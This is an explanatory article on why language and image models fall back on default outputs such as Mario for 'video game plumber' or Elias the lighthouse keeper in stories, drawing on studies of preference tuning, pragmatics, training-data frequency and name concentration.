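When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked for the name of a US state, they mostly got a few, such as California and Texas. When they instead asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a probability distribution over the states, its figures were close to how often each name occurs in RedPajama, a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). The model could describe a range of answers that it did not produce when asked for one at a time.

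*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to verbalized sampling. It compared the method's original prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached a coverage of 92.8% and verbalized sampling 77.6%. Much of that gap seems to come from putting the verbalized sampling instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), because a plain request placed there reached only 76.3%. On these questions, asking for probabilities added very little to asking for many answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a study of book reviews and code, found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to restore variety, though it too points to alignment as the likely cause.

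Where verbalized sampling works, it shows that post-training has not erased the alternatives, as the formula predicts. But it isn't evidence that raters' tastes hid them. In the Tulu 3 test, the method kept diversity at around 30% throughout post-training, including after instruction tuning, before the model was trained on preferences.

### Preference tuning in image models

Developers also tune image generators to score highly on reward models, which rate how well a picture suits a prompt. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether such ratings favour typical pictures. One of their prompts describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. A picture of a cockroach with the correct branch should score higher than a picture of a cat with the wrong one.

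PickScore and HPSv2, two reward models trained on human preferences, ranked the correct picture higher in 25–38% of cases, depending on whether the pictures showed animals, objects or people. A third, ImageReward, did so in 48–62% of cases. The majority of human judges chose correctly in 82–91%. An image model tuned to earn a high PickScore could therefore learn to draw a cat even where people would have accepted a cockroach.

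Here the bias lies mainly in the reward model, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a bias in people. It may not come from preference data. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text and was trained on captioned pictures instead of preferences, did just as badly, at 25–32%. The tasks also differ, since the human judges had to say which picture matched the prompt, while people who supply preferences may pick the one they like.

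*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for the loss of variety in image models tuned to human-preference rewards. Its method corrects for the reward model's biases during training, which improved both preference scores and diversity. At least some of the lost variety therefore seems to result from flaws in the reward rather than from what people actually prefer.

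But image models had famous defaults before this kind of tuning was common. PickScore and ImageReward date from 2023. Somepalli and colleagues found that in 2022 Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already basing generic painted waves on Hokusai's *Great Wave*. Preference tuning can't be necessary for a famous default, although it may have strengthened the defaults of later models. Measuring how much it contributes to the Mario default would require running the prompt "video game plumber" on the same image model before and after the tuning, with the guidance scale unchanged.

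## The case that the famous answer is a reasonable guess

Mario may simply be the right answer to a request for a video game plumber. The model has to guess which plumber the person wants, and there are hardly any besides Mario. Repeated pictures, guidance and preference training all explain him as a side effect of how developers build and run a model, but on this view no such explanation is needed, because a system that understood the request perfectly would draw him too.

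### The dispute over the Italian plumber

The view appears in print mainly in arguments about copyright. In Understanding AI's *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*, the journalist Timothy Lee and the law professor James Grimmelmann described an "Italian plumber problem". They asked Stable Diffusion for a "video game italian plumber" and GPT-4 for "an italian plumber from a video game", and both drew Mario. Lee and Grimmelmann concluded that the models had learned general facts about plumbers, such as that they carry wrenches, and also Nintendo's particular design, down to the white gloves and yellow buttons.

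In *A response to Lee and Grimmelmann*, the law professor Matthew Sag objected that asking for an Italian plumber from a video game is not an innocent combination of a nationality, a job and a video game. Similar combinations, such as Kenyan cyclists or a New Zealand plumber, cause no trouble. He argued that Mario appears because he dominates the training pictures of Italian plumbers from video games. Sag still thinks copied characters are a problem for image models, so he is disputing that the request was neutral more than he is defending the answer.

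An anonymous commenter on Gary Marcus's newsletter went further, claiming that Mario is the only Italian plumber in video games and that the result therefore reflects what the user intended. This is nearly true, though Mario's brother Luigi is another. Marcus replied that Mario was only one example of a larger problem. The commenter's argument can't justify the trademarked characters that DALL-E 3 drew for "animated toys", since anyone can think of other toys.

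### What people think of first

People also have default examples. In the 1970s the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis argued that a typical member of a category shares many features with other members and few with members of other categories. *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories* summarises their account. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, partly because it flies.

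Typical members also come to mind more easily. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, asked 60 people to name as many members of a category as they could in a minute, and had other people rate how good an example each answer was. Better examples tended to be named more often and earlier, though the correlation was moderate for frequency and weaker for order.

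The answers also varied a good deal. The average participant named about 18 animals, out of 69 that at least two people named. Banks and Connell also cite older surveys in which British people most often named football, rugby and tennis as sports, while Americans named American football, baseball and basketball. In *What makes an Image Iconic?*, Zhang, Larlus and Perronnin (2014) asked non-experts which photographs they would use to show someone what a bird species looks like. The ratings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.485 and 0.497 in two groups.

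What comes to mind first depends on how good something is as well as how common it is. Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (*What Comes to Mind?*, 2018) told 400 people about an invented hobby, "flubbing". Participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount, and then gave the first number that came to mind. This number averaged 34 minutes when flubbing less was healthier and 60 when flubbing more was. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 41 and 49 minutes. An amount's frequency and goodness predicted the first numbers better when multiplied than when added.

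The formula for an ideal preference-tuned model has the same form, since it multiplies an answer's probability before tuning by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Preference training could therefore make a model's first answer more like a person's, even as it moves the model away from the proportions in its training data.

People stay close to the familiar even when they try to invent something. *The paradox of creativity in generative AI* calls this following the "path of least resistance". People asked to draw creatures from a distant planet tend to borrow features of animals on Earth, such as symmetrical bodies, sense organs and limbs, even when the instructions call for something beyond their wildest imagination.

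These findings support using defaults in general more than they support choosing Mario. He isn't a prototype in Rosch and Mervis's sense, because hardly any other plumber has white gloves or a letter on his cap. Their account suggests an ordinary plumber in work clothes. Most people would presumably say Mario if asked to name a video game plumber, but someone who requests a picture of one isn't asking for a name.

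### The best single guess

Suppose that 60% of the people who type "video game plumber" want Mario, and that the other 40% would be happy with any ordinary plumber but not with him. If the system draws one picture and each user judges it right or wrong, always drawing Mario succeeds 60% of the time. Sampling in proportion draws Mario 60% of the time and an ordinary plumber 40% of the time, whatever the particular user wants, so its success rate is

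0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Mode-seeking distorts the proportions in the data, but it is the best policy for a single guess, even when that guess is usually wrong. If only 10% of users who asked for a plumber wanted Mario, but no other plumber was as popular, drawing Mario would disappoint 90% of them, and drawing any other plumber would disappoint more.

Some mistakes also cost more than others. A user who wanted Mario and got a stranger can type his name. A user who wanted a stranger and got Mario has to find words that lead away from him, and may face legal trouble after publishing the picture. Suppose an unwanted Mario costs three times as much as an unwanted ordinary plumber. If p is the share of users who want Mario, drawing him has an average cost of 3(1 − p) and drawing an ordinary plumber has an average cost of p. Mario is the better answer only if

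3(1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.75

If there is a 60% chance that the user wants Mario, the expected loss per request is 1.2 for giving Mario and 0.6 for giving an ordinary plumber. The system should therefore give the ordinary plumber, even though that answer is less likely to be right.

The case for always drawing Mario is weaker still when the system offers several pictures, as Midjourney does by returning four for each prompt. If a user needs only one of them to be right, four Marios satisfy 60% of users, four ordinary plumbers satisfy 40%, and two of each satisfy everyone. Sampling in proportion to what users want satisfies about 93%. Users who want Mario get four ordinary plumbers 2.6% of the time, and users who want an ordinary plumber get four Marios 13% of the time. Drawing four Marios is reasonable only if nearly everyone who types the prompt wants him.

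The defence is even weaker for stories about Elias the lighthouse keeper, because few people who ask for "a story" are hoping for one about a lighthouse keeper. If almost any good story would satisfy them, the likeliest one has no advantage, and a model could vary its answers without making anyone worse off.

### What the user could have typed

The share of people typing "video game plumber" who want Mario may be lower than the 60% used so far. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what a speaker means partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. Anyone who wants Mario can type "Mario", which is shorter and clearer, so typing "video game plumber" instead is evidence that the user wants someone else.

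Rational speech act models turn this reasoning into arithmetic. *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation* (2019) describes this family of models as treating interpretation as a problem in game theory or Bayesian inference. The version in *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (2020) includes a "pragmatic listener", who applies Bayes' rule to a speaker's choice of words:

P(i | w) = S(w | i) × P(i) / Σ S(w | j) × P(j)

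Here P(i) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the speaker has i in mind. S(w | i) is the probability that a speaker with i in mind would use the words w. The sum runs over everything the speaker might have in mind.

Suppose now that 60% of all the people who want a picture of a video game plumber want Mario, whatever words they use. Most of them type his name, and only 5% type the generic phrase. Of the people who want someone else, 50% type the phrase. Out of 1,000 people, 600 want Mario and 30 of them use the phrase, while 400 want someone else and 200 of them use it. So 30 of the 230 people who use the phrase, or 13%, want Mario, and an ordinary plumber would be the right answer for the other 87%.

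The order in which examples come to mind strengthens this reply. If Mario is the first video game plumber people think of, many of those who typed the phrase had probably thought of him and still left out his name.

The 5% is invented, though, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of people wanting Mario who type the generic phrase | Chance that a user of the phrase wants Mario |
|---|---|
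| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 75% |

The original 60% is correct only if people who want Mario use the phrase as often as everyone else. If an unwanted Mario is three times as bad as an unwanted ordinary plumber, drawing Mario is never the better choice in this table, though the two choices tie in the last row.

Some people who avoid Mario's name do want a picture of him. In TechnoLlama's *Snoopy Mario Pikachu and reproduction in generative AI*, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz says he typed "Pikachu and an Italian plumber having a beer" to get a picture of Mario with Pikachu. He describes this as tricking the generator and notes that such instructions sometimes get around copyright safeguards. If a system blocks the name, people who want Mario have to describe him, so a vague description becomes better evidence that they want him.

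The wording of the prompt matters as well. Someone who wants an ordinary plumber has little reason to specify that he is Italian. Suppose 5% of the people who want Mario type "Italian plumber from a video game", but only 1% of the others do. If 600 out of 1,000 people want Mario, 30 of them would type that prompt, along with 4 of the others, so Mario would be the right answer 88% of the time. The same theory that counts against drawing Mario for "video game plumber" therefore supports Sag's point about the prompts that Lee and Grimmelmann used.

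### Why captions differ from requests

If people wrote captions the way they write requests, what a model learns from captioned pictures would be a good guide to what users want. Captions for pictures of Mario would then usually name him, and captions that said "video game plumber" without a name would mostly accompany pictures of other plumbers.

*Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018) describes a system designed to write captions that are true of a picture and also distinguish it from similar ones. By that standard, "a plumber" is a poor caption for Mario, because it fits every other plumber equally well.

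A caption can contain both a character's name and a description, as in "Mario, the world's favourite video game plumber". Training on such captions links the description to Mario. If a user types only the description, a pragmatic listener would treat the missing name as evidence that the user doesn't want Mario. An image model may respond only to the words in the prompt, which would explain why caption words worked so well in the CopyCat tests.

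Caption writers also have a finished picture in front of them, while a user may have only a vague idea. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats the user's intent as hidden, so the system must draw it out rather than read it off the prompt. But some users may have no particular plumber in mind, so there is no hidden answer for the model to guess.

Developers can also set a stricter standard than choosing the most likely answer. The prompt rewriter for the image model *Lens* (2026) has instructions to infer only what is "clearly implied by the user input". A request for a video game plumber does not clearly imply Mario.

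### Evidence from real users

On the CopyCat project's website, He and colleagues ask whether a request for a "gotham superhero" necessarily means the user wants Batman. They can't tell from their tests, because the consistency score would be equally high whether the user wanted Mickey Mouse or any cartoon mouse except him.

Simonen and colleagues' study of Midjourney comes closer. They showed 48 people four pictures, each with a prompt, and asked how satisfied they were on a scale from 1 to 7. A picture that matched its prompt averaged 4.6, and a default image averaged 2.4. Midjourney produced these defaults when it didn't recognise words in the prompt, so the low score is weak evidence of how people would rate Mario, who fits every word of "video game plumber".

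A third, more relevant picture was shown with a prompt asking for a woman with a raven on her head, but the researchers had replaced "raven" with a made-up word before generating it. It looked almost as if a raven could be there, and averaged 4.9. People seem fairly tolerant of a picture that roughly fits the words. But the participants had not written the prompts, so the test could not measure how well a picture matched what they wanted.

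Simonen and colleagues also collected 189,432 short prompts that Midjourney users had posted in public chat channels. A log like this could be used to count how often people type "Mario" and how often they type "video game plumber", but not to learn what the second group wanted. Messages in which users enlarged a picture or asked for variations on it would be more informative, but the researchers excluded them because they were studying something else. If a generic prompt returned two Marios and two ordinary plumbers, the picture that the user enlarged would be good evidence of what the user preferred.

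Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind the PickScore reward model, contains more than half a million choices between generated pictures. Researchers could search it for generic prompts where only one picture showed a famous character, and count how often people chose it. This count might overstate how many people wanted the character from the start. Simonen and colleagues point out that users may accept an attractive default instead of working towards something better.

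A simple experiment could replace the invented 5% and 50% with measured figures. Researchers would show some people a picture of Mario and others a picture of an unknown video game plumber, and ask each person what they would type to get a picture of that character. To replace the 60%, they would have to find people who want a picture of a video game plumber and ask them, before they see any picture, which character they have in mind.

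## Do defaults follow fame and frequency in the training data?

Image generators draw Mario by default, and he is both famous and common in pictures on the web. A test of whether models always fall back on the most iconic example in their training data must separate fame from frequency. It must also separate two measures of frequency: the number of training pictures that show something, and its share of the pictures whose captions match the user's words.

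The number of training pictures that show a painting can be high even when the painting's share of the pictures captioned with its title is low. Suppose 5,000 training pictures show one painting, but its title is an everyday phrase that occurs in 200,000 captions. The painting makes up only 2.5% of the pictures with those words. If another painting appears in only 500 pictures, but its title is so unusual that it occurs in just 600 captions, its share is 83%. A model that matched these proportions would draw the second painting from its title far more reliably, despite having trained on a tenth as many pictures of it.

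### Famous titles made of ordinary words

*The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) used the titles of 767 famous works as prompts for five image models. "The Dark Side of the Moon", for example, typically produced the prism and rainbow from the cover of Pink Floyd's album instead of a lunar landscape.

The prompts exclude titles that contain a proper name, such as *Mona Lisa*, so many of the remaining titles could pass for ordinary descriptions. This makes them less specific than a character's name but more specific than a generic request. "The Godfather" almost certainly refers to the film, but someone who types "The Kiss" may just want an image of a kiss.

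The list has 374 works with one standard image (artworks, album covers and press photographs) and 393 films, television series and animations, which have many such images. All are well known, with links to Wikipedia articles in more than 20 languages. Each model made ten pictures per title, and the researchers scored recognition and copying separately.

The recognition score is the share of the ten pictures that evoke the work. A picture counts if an encoder gives it a vector whose cosine with the original's vector is above 0.7. For films and series, it only has to come that close to one of a set of pictures from Google Images. The reuse score covers recognised pictures only. A program cuts each one into 16 patches and counts the patches that closely match some patch of the original. A third score combines the two:

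transformation = recognition × (1 − reuse)

If a work is recognisable in eight pictures out of ten, and three quarters of the patches in those pictures differ from the original, the model scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A perfect copy scores zero, and so does a picture nobody would connect with the work.

| Model | Recognition, still works | Reuse, still works | Recognition, films and series | Reuse, films and series |
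|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Between 38% and 60% of the pictures made from the titles of still works did not evoke the work at all. Pictures made from film and series titles did better, but part of the difference may come from the method, since a picture is more likely to match one of many stills than a single painting. For still works, the recognition score agreed with the majority of three human judges in 91% of 1,000 pairs.

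Models also differed on individual works. Given the title "Nighthawks", Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL each evoked Edward Hopper's painting of a late-night diner in all ten pictures, but Flux Schnell did so in none. The painting is equally famous in all three cases, so the difference must lie in the models or their training data. Stable Diffusion XL also reproduced the painting more closely than Imagen 4 did, with about 81% of the patches in its pictures matching the original, compared with 12% in Imagen 4's.

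Recognition depended heavily on the exact words. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic had a language model replace one word of each title with a synonym, turning "The Scream" into "The Shriek". Only 12–31% of the still works that a model had recognised remained recognisable, and 12–34% of the films and series. Literal descriptions of the picture usually did somewhat better, at 13–35% for still works and 25–46% for films and series. "Shriek" describes Munch's painting as well as "scream" does, so a model that had simply learned to draw the most famous picture fitting a description should still have produced it.

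### Why "The Kiss" does not produce *The Kiss*

To find out what makes a title work, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared the recognition scores of Stable Diffusion 2 with several features of each work. They estimated its training data from LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million captioned pictures. These are rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

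| Feature | Still works | Films and series |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness of the title | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Year of creation | −0.63 | −0.10 |
| Predicted memorability of the image | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Number of matching training pictures | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Number of Wikipedia links | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The uniqueness of a title is its average distance from the most similar captions in the collection. "The Kiss" scores below 0.1 because many captions resemble it. The phrase is common in LAION, but Stable Diffusion 2 almost never produced the famous work. The same happened with "A Night at the Opera" and "Wish You Were Here", which are albums by Queen and Pink Floyd but also phrases people write about an evening out or on a postcard. Training on all those captions does little to connect the words with one particular image.

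The number of matching pictures had only a modest effect, but this is not strong evidence against frequency as an explanation. The measure counts pictures that resemble the work and have its title in the caption, and leaves out how many other pictures have the same words in theirs. In the example of the two paintings, it corresponds to the 5,000 rather than the 2.5%. Uniqueness is probably a better guide to the share, though it measures how similar captions are and not how many competing pictures there are. A more direct test would divide the matching pictures by all the pictures captioned with the title.

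The count also leaves out near-duplicates, which the researchers removed beforehand, but many altered copies remain. For *The Starry Night*, the collection still contained pictures of posters, mugs, T-shirts and tote bags, all of which connect Van Gogh's title with swirling skies and a cypress. Deduplication can therefore leave a strong link between a title and an image intact.

Fame, measured by links to Wikipedia articles, had almost no relation to recognition, and for still works the correlation was not distinguishable from zero. But the list contains only famous works, so this shows only that the most famous works had little advantage over the rest. The effect would probably be larger if the list included obscure paintings.

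Age has the strongest correlation in the table. Older works were easier to produce, perhaps because people have reproduced them often. But about half of the still works are album covers and most of the rest are artworks, and few album covers are older than the 1950s. If Stable Diffusion 2 is better at paintings than at album covers, or if albums tend to have more ordinary titles, the year would correlate with recognition even if age had no effect. Films and series, which all come from a much shorter period, showed hardly any relation with age.

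### Twenty-six iconic photographs

An iconic photograph is a harder case than a character because it is one particular image. *The Iconicity of the Generated Image* (van Noord and Garcia, 2025) tested 26 such photographs, including Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, the raising of the flag on Iwo Jima, and the man who stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square. Earlier research had found about 940,000 appearances of these photographs online, and van Noord and Garcia confirmed that all 26 are in LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M.

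If iconic photographs have an outsized influence on image models, prompts aimed directly at them should reveal it. One study of iconic photographs prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 with each photograph's name, with "A photograph of" followed by the name, and with a description of the scene. It generated 50 pictures for each combination of model, photograph and prompt, or 7,800 in all.

One test used software that estimates how likely a training picture is to have influenced a generated one. The researchers ran it on the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, with a database of a million pictures plus the 26 photographs. They counted a photograph as influential if its average score was at least 1%, a low threshold. Only 8 of the 26 met it when the prompt was the photograph's name, and 18 when it was a description. Only the Iwo Jima photograph had a consistently strong score, between 33% and 60%.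 Even the count of 18 may be too high, because the software seemed to respond more to a shared subject than to a shared composition.

Another test measured how closely the generated pictures resembled the photographs, again using the cosine between vectors:

| Source of the pictures | Similarity to the photograph, name as prompt | Similarity to the photograph, description as prompt | Similarity to one another, name as prompt |
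|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Google Images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When given a name, the models produced pictures that were more like one another than Google's results were, but less like the famous photograph. So the models had a default for the name, but it usually wasn't that photograph.

Van Noord and Garcia suspect that data processing and training weakened the influence of the iconic photographs, because searching LAION for their names finds many similar pictures. But those pictures had an average similarity of 0.67, hardly more than the generated ones, so the names may already be only loosely tied to the photographs in the training data.

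Eight volunteers looked at one Stable Diffusion 3.5 picture for each name and one for each description. They said they recognised the original behind 13% of the pictures made from names and 26% of those made from descriptions. The volunteers were aged 25 to 30, and half came from China, while most of the original photographs show twentieth-century events from an American point of view. Recognition may have been low partly because the volunteers didn't know the originals.

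A better explanation, judging by the pictures, is that the model sometimes drew a prototype or stereotype of one word in the photograph's title, because the many other pictures that share that word outweighed the photograph's fame. The word "migrant" always produced people with dark skin, which van Noord and Garcia count as a mismatch with Lange's *Migrant Mother*. Prompts with "tank" or "soldier" mostly produced pictures that looked like cartoons or video games.

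Alberto Korda's portrait of Che Guevara shows how much depends on the caption. Its title, *Guerrillero heroico*, produced no image that the software or the volunteers connected with the photograph. A description that included Guevara's name gave it the highest influence score of any photograph, 69%, and four of the seven or eight people who answered recognised it. The portrait is on many posters and T-shirts, but sellers presumably caption them with "Che Guevara" rather than the Spanish title.

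### Where the lighthouse stories come from

Elias the lighthouse keeper is a much bigger problem for the idea that defaults follow frequency. Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five versions of the request "write a story", a thousand times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Of the stories, 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

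"Elias" occurred about 900 times as often in these stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. Both the name and lighthouses were rare in amateur fiction. Among 272,600 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, 50 mentioned an Elias and 235 mentioned a lighthouse.

A story request might bring out something that is rare in books but common in the examples that taught the model how to answer such requests. Hamilton and Mimno therefore searched OLMo 3's post-training data and found 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of them, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The table compares how often some of the words occur, per million words, in novels, in those post-training stories and in the stories that OLMo wrote:

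| Word | Novels | OLMo 3's post-training stories | Stories by OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 53 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 22 | 85 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 10 | 1,959 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 10 | 714 |
| Baker | 20 | 12 | 66 |

The order of the names in the post-training stories predicts their order in OLMo's own stories, but the gaps are larger in OLMo's. In the post-training stories, Elara is about twice as common as Elias, and Elias is 2.4 times as common as Mara. In OLMo's stories, those ratios rise to 7.4 and 10.5. Raising the post-training ratios to a power of about 2.7 gives roughly the same result. A typicality bias among raters could produce this kind of sharpening.

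Three names are too few to establish a rule, though, and the other words don't follow it. "Lighthouse", "keeper" and "baker" are about equally common in the post-training stories, but OLMo writes "keeper" eleven times and "lighthouse" thirty times as often as "baker". The lighthouse therefore didn't become a default by appearing in a large share of the examples.

The 11 words become more common with each stage of post-training, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for instruction tuning, 8.0% of those used for preference alignment and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that the later stages have a disproportionate effect. But for the preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers contained just as many lighthouses, preferring one answer over the other would not have pushed the model towards lighthouses.

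Most of the post-training stories came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. So OLMo may have learned about Elias from other chatbots. That would help explain why models from different companies share a setting, but not how it became the default in the first of them.

The models differ in some of their defaults. Gemini accounts for most of the Eliases, while GPT tends to use Mara and OLMo tends to use Elara. Claude rarely uses any of these names, but it mentions lighthouses more than the others do, and it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". If the default came straight from the web text that all four companies collect, the models would probably agree more on the names.

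Hamilton and Mimno also suggest an untested explanation. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, or contain adult content. If alignment teaches models to avoid both, the safest remaining examples may be gentle stories about invented people in old-fashioned jobs, so Elias would have become a default partly because he isn't famous.

### Common names and default names

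First names allow a more exact comparison, because governments publish how many people have each one. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models and versions of models. Each story had to include five given objects or figures in a fixed order, so the prompts were more specific than "write a story". Still, in ordinary use, the average model gave its most common name to 21% of its named characters.

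In English, the most frequent names were Elara (18.0% of named characters), Tiber (12.3%), Leo (7.5%), Elias (4.8%) and Maya (4.5%). The top five in the American birth register for 2008 were Jacob, Michael, Ethan, Emma and Isabella, each with 0.6–0.7% of births. The two lists share no names, and the same is true of the Spanish and German lists. Novelists may not name characters the way parents name babies, but the comparison with novels gives the same result for Elara and Elias.

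French is the exception, because Leo was both the most popular name in the 2020 register, with 0.7% of births, and the most frequent name in the French stories, with 16.6% of characters. The models seem to have picked the most common name and exaggerated its frequency. Elias is also fairly common among newborns in Berlin, at 0.7%, and accounts for 10.0% of characters in German. A default can therefore be a popular name, but popularity doesn't reliably predict which name will be the default.

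When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, the share of characters whose names appear in the official register fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. If defaults followed frequency in human writing, the next most common real names should have taken over. Google's Gemma 3 replaced Tiber (68 characters) with Hemlock (44), and Ministral 3 replaced Elias (30) with Veyra (42). Llama 3.3, which seldom named its characters before the ban, called 78 of them Zorvath. However, the ban itself may have suggested that the user wanted unusual names.

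In their own remedy, the model writes the story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program picks a set, favouring names the model has not overused. The chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the register. Most of the improvement came from the blanks and the five proposals, which alone reduced repetition by 89%.

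### Words that Midjourney does not know

A model has no famous example to default to when a prompt uses a word it hasn't learned. Simonen and colleagues wrote 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to have learned, including invented names, scrambled words, web addresses, abbreviations, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They looked for terms that were missing or rare in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned pictures.

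Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures for each prompt. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 results by eye and found ten images that recurred across unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where a hat would be. Some resemble the style of a period or painter, such as Caspar David Friedrich, but the researchers did not identify any as a particular famous work.

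One of the prompts was "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham. Midjourney's training data almost certainly contains plenty of pictures of ham, but the model can't learn the word "kinkku" from them if their captions call it something else. Adding "in the style of cubism" changed the look of the default image but left its subject recognisable. In longer prompts, the words Midjourney had learned usually determined the image, and the default images disappeared.

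All 520 pictures started from the same seed, a number that fixes the starting noise. With other seeds, the same prompts led to different default images that shared only some motifs. This makes sense if an unknown word has almost no effect on the picture, because the noise then determines nearly everything. Some of the sameness in the first test therefore came from using a single seed.

The researchers then looked for default images in ordinary use by searching the 757,728 pictures that Midjourney had made from their collection of short prompts. They grouped similar pictures and removed any group whose prompts shared a word or had similar meanings. This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, or 4.8% of the total. This figure doesn't estimate how common default images are on Midjourney, because the sample excluded prompts longer than 25 characters and depended on the thresholds the researchers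 chose.

None of the ten images from the first test appeared in this larger collection, where most seeds were random, but the same kinds of motif did, including portraits, dreamlike scenes and intricate cityscapes, along with towns on floating islands. Older versions of Midjourney tended to have simpler and more abstract defaults than recent ones.

Simonen and colleagues think the model falls back on generic or frequent visual patterns, but they could not check because Midjourney's training data is secret. Their idea fits the way guidance works. If a prompt has no effect, the prompted and unprompted noise estimates are nearly the same, so the result should be close to what the model would draw with no prompt. Frequency would still matter, but across the whole training set, regardless of the user's words.

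People mind the failure more when it is easier to see. In the survey of 48 people, the picture without its raven was well liked. When the researchers replaced "leaves and flowers" with a nonsense word in another prompt, the mismatch was easier to see, and average satisfaction was only 2.6 out of 7.

### When fame predicts the default

For image models, the fame of a work or character matters less than what else the user's words could refer to. Van Noord and Garcia used a photograph of Buzz Aldrin named "A man on the moon", which is as plain a description as "the kiss". It was one of the two photographs their volunteers recognised most often, and 86% recognised it from the name alone. Almost every real photograph of a person on the moon comes from a few Apollo missions and shows much the same suit, ground and black sky, whereas photographs of a kiss vary widely.

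Mario is also a likely default because few other video game plumbers are well known, and he has the same cap, moustache and overalls in thousands of different pictures. This is consistent with the CopyCat finding that caption words are the most effective way to get a model to generate a character. A famous default is most likely when the words in a request mostly appear with one subject in the training data, and that subject looks much the same in every picture.

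This is still an inference from prompts that were mostly titles, names or descriptions of a known target. To test it on vague requests, researchers could take a few hundred phrases like "video game plumber", find the matching captions in an open training set, and measure what share of their pictures show the same subject. They could then compare that share with how often a model trained on the set draws the subject, with and without guidance. If the share predicts the default much better than fame or the raw number of pictures does, the simple version of the training-data explanation would be wrong, but a more careful version could still be right.

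Fame and frequency don't explain the defaults in stories. The names Elias and Elara are neither famous nor common in human writing, and even the examples used in post-training contain them too rarely to explain why models default to them. Fame may also fail to predict the defaults of image models after heavy preference tuning, but none of these studies compared the same image model before and after such tuning.

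A default can also make a name famous. 404 Media reports that searches for "Elias Thorne" spiked in early 2026, after chatbots had been using the name. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents other default names on the web, such as Claude's Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They appear as experts and staff on fake institutional pages, and as recurring characters in books by a pen name with 88 titles on Amazon. If developers train future models on these pages, the names will be frequent in the training data, and a researcher who looks only at that data could attribute a new default to that frequency and miss that an earlier default made the names frequent.

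## Do models lack alternatives, or only fail to offer them?

A chatbot that keeps writing about lighthouses may have learned very few other stories, or it may have learned thousands and hardly ever produce them. A change in sampling, a different prompt or further tuning may bring out stories it has learned, but it needs new training data to produce those it hasn't.

It is unclear what counts as having learned the alternatives. Suppose again that 60% of the training pictures of video game plumbers show Mario. A model might be able to produce an ordinary plumber when a user asks for one, state that Mario's share is 60%, or produce Mario for about 60 of 100 separate requests for a video game plumber. A model that can do one of these may not be able to do the others.

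### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for rare outputs by collecting 1.13 million poems from 16 open models. They had 19 models write a request for each combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and each of the 16 models then answered all of the roughly 70,000 requests. The requests were worded so differently that no single phrasing is likely to explain why the poems resemble each other.

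They measured the resemblance between two poems by dividing the number of distinct content words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two poems with 20 such words each and four in common would score 4/36, or 0.11. Haiku had the highest average score, 0.159, and couplets the lowest, 0.082.

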